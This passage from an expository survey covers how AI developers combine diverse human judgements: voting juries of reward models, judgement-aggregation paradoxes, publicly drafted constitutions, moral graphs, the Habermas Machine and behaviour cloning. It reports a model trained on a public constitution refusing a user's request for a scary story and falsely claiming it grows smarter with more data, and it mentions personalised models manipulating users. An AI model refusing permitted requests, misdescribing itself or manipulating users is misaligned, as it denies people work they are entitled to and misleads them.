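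Freedman uses these personal models as a jury. The language model generates varied replies, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule selects the winner. Developers can inspect the votes and change the jury without retraining the language model. When values shift, they collect a small set of comparisons from new participants, fit only those participants' weights and add the participants to the jury. Freedman's demonstration used simulated annotators representing the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so it shows that the procedure works but not that it would track a real population.

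A jury still needs a rule for combining its votes, and Freedman found that the choice of rule could substantially affect the outcome. The main version uses instant-runoff voting because near-duplicate replies don't change its result. This rule repeatedly eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices. When the three camps vote on all four outputs, it eliminates D immediately because nobody ranks D first, while the Borda and Copeland rules both select D from the same votes. Arrow's theorem applies to the jury's rankings too, but here the developers at least choose the rule openly.

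### A model for each user

Developers can avoid combining preferences by giving each user a model that fits her own. In the earlier example, each of the three camps would then always get its favourite output, which is worth 10 to its members, instead of the mixture, which is worth 3.67. Gârbacea argues that this personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.

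The system can learn a compact description of each user, train a small set of extra parameters for her, or include her past conversations and stated preferences in the prompt. The last option needs no training, but a long history may not fit in the prompt, and instructions may alter a model's style more easily than its reasoning. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, sometimes from only a few examples per user. Cost also seems less of an obstacle than it once did, since a single graphics processor can serve thousands of sets of personal parameters.

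Sparse data remain a problem for subtle preferences. If ten comparisons must cover five unrelated qualities, each quality gets two. If people contradict themselves about 25% of the time, as in the repeated-label study mentioned earlier, about three quarters of users would give contradictory answers on at least one of the five qualities. Gârbacea responds that some preferences, such as preferred style, are fairly stable, and that a system can ask when it is unsure. This is reasonable for formality or length but less convincing for political or moral questions, where a wrong guess could be offensive and even a correct one could be intrusive, because the system may have inferred it from conversations about something else.

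Accurate personalisation creates other risks. A model that learns which political perspective a user prefers may stop showing her any others, and one that has learned which arguments persuade her could use them to manipulate her. Gârbacea also warns that satisfying people's current preferences could discourage them from reconsidering those preferences. Shared models also narrow the range of opinion. In research that Gârbacea cites, essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after people used language models extensively. Gârbacea therefore proposes personalising within limits, with some guaranteed exposure to other views. Users might want that, since many would rather not see only views they already agree with.

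Other decisions can't be left to individual users because they affect everyone. A model shouldn't help a user harass a neighbour just because her profile predicts that she would rate the help highly. Gârbacea would personalise style, format and level of detail freely, apply safeguards to value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for all users. These shared rules cover some of the most disputed questions in annotation, so developers still need a way to combine people's judgements about them.

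The boundary is open to dispute, as with the two dates for Malaysia's independence. If a chatbot treats the date as a matter of fact, it should give every user the same answer, but if it treats the date as a matter of perspective, it could reasonably give different answers to users in Sabah and in Kuala Lumpur.

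## Combining judgements on linked questions and in written principles

Annotators often answer several questions whose answers depend on one another. Suppose three annotators agree that a chatbot should give an answer if it is both safe and helpful, and should otherwise withhold it. They judge one answer as follows:

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes |
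| Annotator B | yes | no | no |
| Annotator C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each annotator applied the rule correctly, but the majority answers break it, because following them would make the chatbot withhold an answer that is safe and helpful. In the earlier example with three unrelated items, nobody gave the full set of majority answers either, but anyone could have held that set without contradiction, whereas nobody who accepts the rule could hold this one.

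The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986. In their best-known example, two of three judges find that there was a valid contract, two find that the defendant's conduct would breach it, and two find him not liable. Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

Adding annotators may not prevent majority judgements from contradicting each other. Suppose 65% of a population would call an answer safe, 65% would call it helpful, and the two opinions are unrelated. Only about 42% would then call it both, so the majority in a large pool will almost certainly call the answer safe and call it helpful, but deny that it is both. Liu and Xia (2021) proved in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* that, under mild conditions, the probability of a contradiction is zero, shrinks towards zero as the group grows, or doesn't shrink at all, depending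 largely on how people's judgements are distributed. They also note that there is little real data on how often the problem occurs, partly because bodies such as courts vote rarely and in private.

### List and Pettit's theorem

The problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, considered every rule that takes people's yes/no judgements on a set of claims and returns one set of judgements for the group. The claims include two independent ones, such as "safe" and "helpful", the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all of these conditions:

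- It works for any judgements people might make, provided that each person's own judgements are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- It treats all people alike, so exchanging two people's judgements never changes the result (anonymity).
- It treats all claims alike. The group's judgement on a claim depends only on people's judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim (systematicity).
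- The group's judgements are complete and consistent, and include every listed claim that follows from them.

The proof for the three annotators starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of people who accept a claim can matter. Two annotators accept "safe", two "helpful" and two "not both". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three claims, which contradict one another. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects "not both" and must accept "both". But "both" implies "safe", which the group rejects because it also has only two votes. The same argument works for any larger odd number of people. With an even number, half may accept "both" and half "not both", and a rule that treats these two claims alike must either accept them together or reject them together.

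The theorem resembles Arrow's, but applies to judgements on connected claims instead of rankings. Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, and List and Pettit call it somewhat more controversial than the others. A developer may have good reason to treat the question of whether an answer is safe differently from the question of whether to give it.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

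In premise-based voting, the group votes on whether the answer is safe and whether it is helpful, and the rule then determines whether the chatbot should give it. Here both votes are yes, so the chatbot gives the answer and the composite is (yes, yes, yes). The composite is consistent and keeps the majority's view on each reason, but it overrules two of the three annotators on what the chatbot should do.

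Premise-based voting can even produce a decision that every voter opposes. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if, and only if, the danger is serious, the device would work and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a vote on the premises would commit them to making the sacrifice.

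In conclusion-based voting, the annotators vote only on whether to give the answer. Two vote to withhold it, so the chatbot does. A unanimous decision always stands under this method, but the group can be left with no reason for its decision, as it is here. If a user asks why the chatbot withheld the answer, it can't say that the answer was unsafe or that it was unhelpful, because a majority rejects each explanation. Training on the conclusion alone also hides the difference between B's objection and C's, which makes it harder for a model to learn what to do with an answer that is plainly safe but useless.

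If the questions have correct answers, the two methods lead to different mistakes. Suppose that each annotator judges safety correctly 70% of the time and helpfulness correctly 70% of the time, and that all errors are independent. The table shows how often three annotators reach the right decision.

| The answer is really | Right decision | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
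| Safe and helpful | Give it | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two | Withhold it | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Withhold it | 95% | 98% |

An annotator recognises a good answer only 49% of the time, because doing so requires getting both judgements right, so pooling votes on the conclusion doesn't help. A vote on the premises corrects errors on each question separately, but it lets more bad answers through. A developer who fears harmful answers more than needless refusals may still prefer a vote on the conclusion.

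Premise-based voting also requires the group to agree on which questions are premises. List and Pettit observe that nothing about a claim marks it as prior to the others. One annotator may judge safety and helpfulness first and derive a verdict from them, while another may be sure that a reply is unacceptable and conclude that it must be unsafe in some way. Whoever designs the annotation form decides which of these ways of reasoning it follows.

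Developers could instead choose a whole set of answers at once, such as the consistent set that matches the annotators' answers most often. In the example, each annotator's own set gets five matches out of nine, so three sets tie for first. Counting the last question twice favours withholding the answer, but B's reason and C's reason remain tied. This method always produces a position that a consistent person could hold. However, someone has to decide how much weight each question gets, and in close cases the result depends on that choice.

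List and Pettit describe other ways around the problem that drop a different condition. If an odd number of people can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no, the majority answers will match those of the person in the middle. Annotators who agreed about helpfulness and differed only in how cautious they were about safety would fit this pattern, so the composite would be a real contributor's view. Discussion might bring a group closer to the pattern, though List and Pettit note doubts about whether it does.

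A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it votes on k questions and accepts only claims with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, its judgements can't contradict one another. With three questions, a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes, so the annotators in the example would decide nothing. With 75 questions, it needs more than about 98.7%. Finally, the group can let one person decide, which guarantees consistency but makes everyone else's judgements advisory.

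### Separate ratings for safety and helpfulness

Reward modelling involves the same choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of RLHF that optimise several attributes, such as helpfulness and toxicity. Developers use a premise-based method if they average the ratings for each attribute and then combine the averages with a formula. If they instead ask annotators which reply is better overall, the method is conclusion-based.

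Whether the two methods differ depends on the formula. Suppose each "yes" in the example counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the overall score is safety plus helpfulness. The annotators' totals are 2, 1 and 1, which average 4/3. The average ratings are 2/3 for safety and 2/3 for helpfulness, which also add up to 4/3. The two methods agree for any weighted sum, provided all annotators use the same weights.

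However, adding the ratings lets a reply make up for being unsafe by being very helpful, which all three annotators reject. Multiplying them would respect the annotators' rule, because an unsafe reply would score zero, but the result then depends on the order of the steps. Multiplying the average ratings gives 4/9, while averaging each annotator's product gives 1/3. If the chatbot gave only replies that scored above 0.4, it would give this one under the first calculation and withhold it under the second. A developer who collects both separate and overall ratings can at least find the cases where they conflict and look at why.

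### A constitution drafted from public votes

Written principles raise the problem on a larger scale. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, is a form of the AI feedback described earlier. A model revises and compares replies using principles sampled from a list called a constitution, and developers train the model on the results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

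The public can read a constitution without having had any part in writing it. The 2022 researchers, quoted by Conitzer and colleagues, said they constructed their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". The constitution Anthropic later published for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice and other organisations' principles.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried to write a constitution from public votes instead. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but they couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tracking tools. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted spam.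 Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter probably excluded a large part of the public.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements.

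The researchers kept 275 of these. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones they judged irrelevant. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it also kept most people from voting on a contested question.

To select from the 275, a computer sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

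share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group supports it. It scores only 0.57 if 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support it, even though about 83% of all participants agree. The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length so that the training method would work. This put the cutoff at 0.723, the score a statement gets if about 85% of each group supports it.

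*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller opinion group more than a simple majority would, but it doesn't protect minorities within the groups. If a tenth of each group firmly opposes a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.81 and passes.

It also removes disagreements without settling them. The voters considered one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution includes neither. The trained model still has to respond when individual rights and the common good conflict, but the participants did not agree on how it should.

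### From statements to a trained model

Three researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles. Participants had voted on the original statements, but not on the merged principles or on the constitution as a whole.

Merging statements into one principle can lower support, for the same reason that few people may call an answer both safe and helpful. The principle that responses should encourage the common good, inspire peaceful dialogue and help communities flourish combines three statements. If 85% of people agreed with each of three statements, as few as 55% might agree with all three. The actual loss of support was probably small for statements as uncontroversial as these.

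Merging was meant to prevent any idea from counting several times, but some repetition remained. At least five of the 75 principles are about truth or factual accuracy, while only one is about creativity. The researchers did not weight principles by importance, so if training samples each principle equally often, at least five times as many judgements will be based on truth or factual accuracy as on creativity, even though nobody voted for that ratio.

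Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
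|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores summarise how often human raters preferred one model to another. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. The difference in harmlessness just was, although the abstract calls the models equivalent on both. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the better model about 53% of the time. (The table in the paper labels these scores "harmfulness", but the text discusses them as harmlessness.)

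The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of stereotypes, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. However, its answers to opinion-survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion. The model trained on the public's principles therefore matched the public's opinions slightly less well, possibly because the public had asked for a model that doesn't share opinions.

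An agreeable principle can produce behaviour that its supporters may not have wanted, as some individual replies show. The public constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. The people who voted for that principle may have been thinking of threatening chatbots, and they never saw how it would affect a request for a scary story. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed that it became smarter the more data it was exposed to, which is hard to reconcile with the constitution's many principles on honesty.

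These are selected examples, and the study did not directly measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. They suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour, letting them deliberate, and asking for judgements on particular cases as well as general principles.

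### Principles inferred from judgements of replies

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) worked in the opposite direction, from judgements on particular replies to general rules. It compared public views with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of whom lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

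Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts whose ideal response was open to dispute. Three of the replies expressed different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good reply. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

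The 80% figure is weaker evidence for the Model Spec than it seems. The model that applied the document had already been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with many participants even without the document. OpenAI doesn't report how often it would have. The figure is also an average, so it could reflect slight disagreement with everyone or constant disagreement with a minority.

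OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into rules. In the automated one, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the judgements and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that, in one conversation, participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read the explanations of a much larger group.

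Any set of rankings fits more than one rule. Suppose participants prefer a reply that declines to mock a conspiracy theory. They may want the chatbot to be polite, to stay neutral or to avoid lecturing, and each rule would give different results in other cases. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they meant, and lists this as a limitation. Participants also judged each prompt in isolation, so someone who accepted an erotic reply did not have to weigh it against the safety of children who might use the same model.

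OpenAI staff then considered the proposals alongside safety policy, product plans and risks that participants couldn't see, such as mass political persuasion. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's views but had no authority over the result. Huang and colleagues' participants came closer to authority, because a fixed threshold determined which statements went into the constitution, but the model trained on it was a research model.

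OpenAI has continued to treat public input as advice. In its February 2025 update of the Model Spec, it had already mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that it keeps revising the Spec as it learns from users, deployment and public feedback, and that collective alignment is one of the feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

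### Moral graphs

A list of principles doesn't indicate which of them should prevail in a given situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting this information directly. In moral graph elicitation, people contribute values, which the researchers distinguish from preferences, goals and norms, and record them on "values cards". The graph consists of entries of the form

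(context, values card 1, values card 2)

where the second card is considered wiser than the first in that context. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether to leave university. One card might describe respecting her choice, and another helping her find out what she really wants. An entry could record the second as wiser for a student in distress, and a different entry could record the reverse for someone who has already thought it through.

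This preserves more of what contributors think than the 75 equally weighted principles did. It also limits the damage from disagreement, because a value disputed in one context can still be kept in others. But developers still need a rule for combining people's judgements of wisdom. Majority votes could form a Condorcet cycle, which would leave no card wisest. Whoever defines a context also influences which value wins by choosing how broad to make it.

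### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, the system described earlier that writes group statements, takes a different approach. It produces a text that no participant wrote, then asks the participants whether they endorse it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes the procedure, which usually involved groups of five people in the United Kingdom:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
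2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule that near-duplicates can't distort selects the best.
3. The members rank several statements chosen in this way and write critiques of the winner.
4. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the members rank those.
5. The members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

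To compare the machine with people, the researchers gave 75 groups a human mediator, who received a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were trained amateurs, so the result doesn't show the machine is better than a professional.

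In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 64–68% of the time, possibly only because they had put more work into it. The researchers tested this in another experiment, with 245 people, in which some of the later statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the critiques themselves made a difference.

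After about two thirds of the discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This is direct evidence of endorsement, which the public constitution and OpenAI's rule changes both lacked. After the other third, participants still thought their own words expressed their view better.

One objection is that the machine writes every statement members rank, so it could favour one side by how it frames the options, even if the vote is fair. The researchers reply that the selection rule gives every member equal weight. They also tested whether groups moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned, and found no statistically significant link. But the estimate was positive and came from only about 125 group discussions, so a modest influence remains possible. Members can also object through their critiques,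 which they couldn't do with Anthropic's merged principles.

Another objection is that a statement designed to win approval will play down dissent. The researchers checked this by placing opinions and statements on a scale from agreement to disagreement with the question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their critiques raised their influence to slightly more than their share of the group.

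That is good evidence that the machine's statements didn't simply favour the majority, but weaker evidence that they preserved dissent, because a bland statement halfway between two positions can get the same score as one that sets out both. Independent raters saw no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view. The researchers point out that a statement can describe a disagreement without resolving it, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. If so, a developer can't treat a statement's high endorsement rating as proof that everyone accepts its position.

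Opinions also shifted during the process. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of the question rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge in this way. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

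This convergence is welcome if people encountered good arguments they hadn't considered, but less so if they yielded to a summary because it was fluent. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support deliberation in ways that enhance its human and relational side. The Habermas Machine removes much of this, since members never talk to one another. Its researchers acknowledge the loss of non-verbal cues and personal relationships, but argue that private mediation costs less and lets quieter people contribute equally. They also concede that the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

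Developers could use a similar process to write principles for a model, but it would take far longer than voting on Polis. At about 15 minutes a question, a group would need nearly 19 hours to discuss 75 principles. The process would also reduce the risk of contradictions within each text, but not between texts. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A group that discusses one question at a time could likewise endorse statements on taxes, defence and other spending that no single budget could satisfy.

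## How pooled demonstrations become one policy

Developers can also train a policy directly on demonstrations, which roboticists call behaviour cloning. Two skilled demonstrators often handle the same situation differently. The training loss, which measures how far the policy is from the demonstrations, largely determines what happens to those differences.

### What each loss does with a disagreement

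Suppose half of a group of drivers steer 30 degrees left of an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right. Counting left as negative, a policy that always steers at angle a has an average squared error of

½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

The loss is smallest when a = 0, so the policy drives straight at the obstacle, which every driver avoided. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the mean minimizes the loss.

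In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note that minimizing absolute error gives the median instead of the mean. If 60% of the drivers steer left, the mean is 6 degrees left, which may still hit the obstacle, while the median is the full 30 degrees left. With only two actions, absolute error therefore works like a majority vote. With an even split, every angle between the two has the same absolute error, so the loss does not favour steering around the obstacle.

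Cross-entropy, the loss used for soft labels, keeps both actions. If the developers sort steering angles into categories, the policy that minimizes this loss is the mixture of the drivers' choices, steering left half the time, right half the time and never straight ahead.

The range of policies the model can represent matters most. Osa and colleagues show that minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising cross-entropy also maximises likelihood, but it allows a policy with two peaks.

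When a policy can have only one peak, the result depends on how training measures its distance from the demonstrators. The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities has two directions:

forward KL = average of log(demonstrators' probability / policy's probability), over the demonstrators' actions

reverse KL = average of log(policy's probability / demonstrators' probability), over the policy's actions

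Likelihood training minimises forward KL, which is large when the demonstrators do something the policy almost never does. Reverse KL is large when the policy does something the demonstrators almost never do. Suppose each group of drivers varies around its preferred angle with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the policy must be a single bell curve.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
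| Centred straight ahead, standard deviation about 30 degrees | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Centred 30 degrees left, standard deviation 5 degrees | 35 | 0.69 |

Forward KL favours the wide curve, which covers both groups but puts about a quarter of its probability within 10 degrees of straight ahead, while reverse KL favours the narrow one, which matches half the drivers well and leaves out the rest. In the experiments in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), policies trained with forward KL likewise steered between the demonstrated actions, and those trained with reverse KL settled on one of them.

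Reverse KL is safer near an obstacle, but it tends to drop minorities. With a 60/40 split, its value is about 0.51 for a policy that copies the majority and 0.92 for one that copies the minority. It is also hard to calculate, because developers have the demonstrators' actions but not the probabilities behind them. In 2018, Osa and colleagues knew of no method that minimised it exactly. If the policy can have two peaks, developers don't have to choose between forward and reverse KL, because both are zero when the policy matches the mixture of demonstrations.

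### Mixtures and products

If developers have a separate model of each demonstrator, they can average the models' probabilities to get the mixture, or multiply the probabilities and rescale the results to get a product of experts. The two methods can favour quite different outputs.

| | Reply X | Reply Y | Reply Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Demonstrator B | 1% | 29% | 70% |
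| Mixture | 35.5% | 29% | 35.5% |
| Product | 7% | 86% | 7% |

The mixture mostly produces one person's favourite or the other's, while the product mostly produces Y, which is neither person's favourite but which both would sometimes write. A milder version of the product takes the square root of each product before rescaling and gives Y 63% of the time. Of all policies, that version has the lowest average reverse KL from the two demonstrators, and the mixture has the lowest average forward KL.

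In a product of the demonstrators' models, an output becomes unlikely if any one model gives it a very low probability. This is useful when the demonstrators know about different dangers. A doctor would rarely write a reply with the wrong dose, and a lawyer would rarely write one that breaks privacy law, so the product of their models would avoid both errors. But multiplying the bell curves of the two groups of drivers gives a narrower curve centred on the obstacle, because each curve gives driving straight ahead a tiny probability and the other group's steering angle a far smaller one. A product therefore depends on the probabilities the models assign to actions the demonstrators almost never took, which is where the models have the least data.

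### Matching every step but no whole sequence

When a task takes several steps, even a policy that mixes the demonstrators' actions in the right proportions at each step can produce sequences that nobody demonstrated. Suppose two demonstrators do different things at each of ten steps, and the policy copies each of them half the time. If it chooses independently at every step, it reproduces each person's full sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so it matches one of them about 0.2% of the time. The other 1,022 possible sequences combine actions from both people, but a tester who checked one step at a time would find that the policy matched the demonstrators' proportions perfectly.

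Some of these combinations are harmless. A kitchen robot can wash the carrots when one cook would and peel the potatoes when another would. But a robot that starts to pass an obstacle on the left and then switches to the right may hit it.

The usual repair is to let the policy see what it has already done. The probability of a whole sequence is

P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

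At the first step, the policy is still equally likely to copy either demonstrator. If it copies the first, it continues as she did, because every demonstration that began this way is hers. It now produces each person's full sequence half the time, even if the developers never recorded who gave which demonstration.

A policy trained on pooled demonstrations can mix different people's behaviour in one sequence if its memory is too short. Suppose two people contribute equal numbers of demonstrations of a ten-step task, and they differ only at the first and last steps. If the policy's input covers only the previous five steps, then at step ten it no longer includes the first step, so half the policy's sequences combine one person's beginning with the other's ending.

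If the policy has a 1% chance of slipping into the other person's action at each step after the first, about 9% of its sequences will contain a slip. After a slip, the policy is in a situation that no demonstrator was ever in, so the demonstrations don't show how to continue. Osa and colleagues describe how such errors lead to further errors. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned to steer from camera images paired with a driver's steering angles, and this simple form of imitation could soon take the car off the road. Giving a policy a longer history can make the problem worse, because it may learn to repeat its previous action instead of responding to its current situation.

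### Choosing whom to imitate and sticking to it

Another repair is to choose a style at the start and keep it for the whole sequence. Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, do this with a latent code, a hidden label learned during training. One network assigns each complete demonstration to a category, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions from the category and the current situation. When the policy is used, the developers pick a category, or draw one at random, and hold it fixed. Two categories would solve the ten-step example.

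The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that could reach for any of four targets, with 600 demonstrations for each. The method reached the intended target 98% of the time. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 33% of trials, and about three quarters of its successes were on the same target. With a continuous latent code drawn at random, the success rate was 49.5%. The demonstrations came from trained policies rather than people, and four separate targets are unusually easy to tell apart.

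When a latent code is learned from human demonstrations, its categories may not correspond to people. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which presents a portable system for controlling robot arms by hand, found that people doing the same two-armed task brought the arms together in different places. But one person's meeting point also shifted when the equipment was in a different room, so a latent code learned from these movements could group them by room instead of by person.

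Developers who record each demonstrator's identity can avoid this confusion. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) gives every teacher a short list of numbers, called a persona, which the policy takes as an input. In a simple navigation task, the model correctly learned that two identical teachers behaved alike and that two different ones didn't. But when it acted without help, it averaged over the personas at each step, so it could still switch from imitating one teacher to another halfway. This did no harm because every route led to the goal. In tasks where switching could cause failure, developers would need to draw one persona at the start and keep it.

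The paper also describes how a policy can appear uncertain when it has learned from two teachers who recommend different but equally good actions. A system that asks for help whenever it is uncertain will then keep asking, even though either action would work. The paper's remedy is for the system to ask only when it predicts that it won't make enough progress alone.

### Whether generative policies keep several strategies

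A diffusion policy's action distribution can have many peaks without an explicit code. The policy starts from random noise and refines it in stages into an action, so different noise can lead to different actions in the same situation.

*Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) tests whether policies use this ability. It introduces D3IL, a set of simulated robot tasks with human demonstrations. In one task, the robot has to get past six obstacles from a fixed starting point, and the dataset contains four demonstrations of each of the 24 possible routes. In another, the robot pushes two blocks into two target zones, which it can do in four ways. The researchers scored diversity from 0, when a policy always uses the same strategy from a given starting point, to 1, when it uses every available strategy equally often.

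| Policy | Success, obstacles | Diversity, obstacles | Success, pushing | Diversity, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no history | 67% | 0 | 52% | 0 |
| Deterministic, with history | 83% | 0 | 86% | 0 |
| Latent code | 85% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Clusters of actions, with history | 75% | 0.84 | 72% | 0.79 |
| Diffusion, no history | 64% | 0.80 | 57% | 0.80 |
| Diffusion, with history | 93% | 0.90 | 85% | 0.86 |

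On the obstacle task, a diversity of 0.90 is equivalent to using about 17 of the 24 routes equally often, and 0.22 to using two. The latent-code policy could have represented more strategies, but training seems to have made little use of the code.

The two diffusion policies' success rates differ by nearly 30 percentage points on both tasks. The better policy used a history of five observations, but it also used a different kind of network, a transformer, so history may account for only part of the gain. Policies with the same design as the better one improved steadily with longer histories. In another design, which planned several actions at once, lengthening both the history and the plan reduced success and diversity.

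The deterministic policies did better than the steering example would lead us to expect. They take the same route every time, so each trained copy should either always get past the obstacles or always fail. Judging by the averages and their spread, four of six copies without history appear to have succeeded, and five of six with it. Once the robot drifts to one side, most of the nearby demonstrations also went that way, so their average can be a usable route.

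D3IL's diversity score is based on strategies rather than on the people who demonstrated them. Jia and colleagues deliberately collected about the same number of demonstrations for each strategy, so a high score doesn't mean that a policy uses the strategies in the proportions people would choose freely. It also doesn't show that the policy moves like any of the demonstrators when it follows a strategy.

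On more ordinary datasets, generative policies often don't keep several strategies. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared them with policies trained on squared error across 28 common tests, using the same networks for both. The generative policies did clearly better on only a few tasks, which required high precision. The researchers also sampled many actions in situations where people could reasonably do different things, such as pushing a T-shaped block from directly in line with its axis of symmetry, and the actions formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 samples reduced success on that task only from 97% to 95%. If the policy had kept both a left and a right route, averaging them should have made the policy fail.

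Pan and colleagues then replaced the human demonstrations of one precise task, hanging up a tool, with those of a policy that always acted the same way. The generative policy still did better, succeeding 72% of the time against 64%. They conclude that its advantage doesn't come from capturing several strategies. But the gap was much larger on the human demonstrations, 78% to 58%, so variation between demonstrations may still explain part of the advantage.

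The results are consistent with D3IL, where people recorded 24 routes from the same starting point. A robot that works from camera images almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so each image in its training data comes with one recorded action. Reproducing that action fits the data perfectly, even if another demonstrator would have done something else. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) likewise attributes the lack of variety to how developers build datasets, and adds that diffusion policies come close to memorising datasets of this size.

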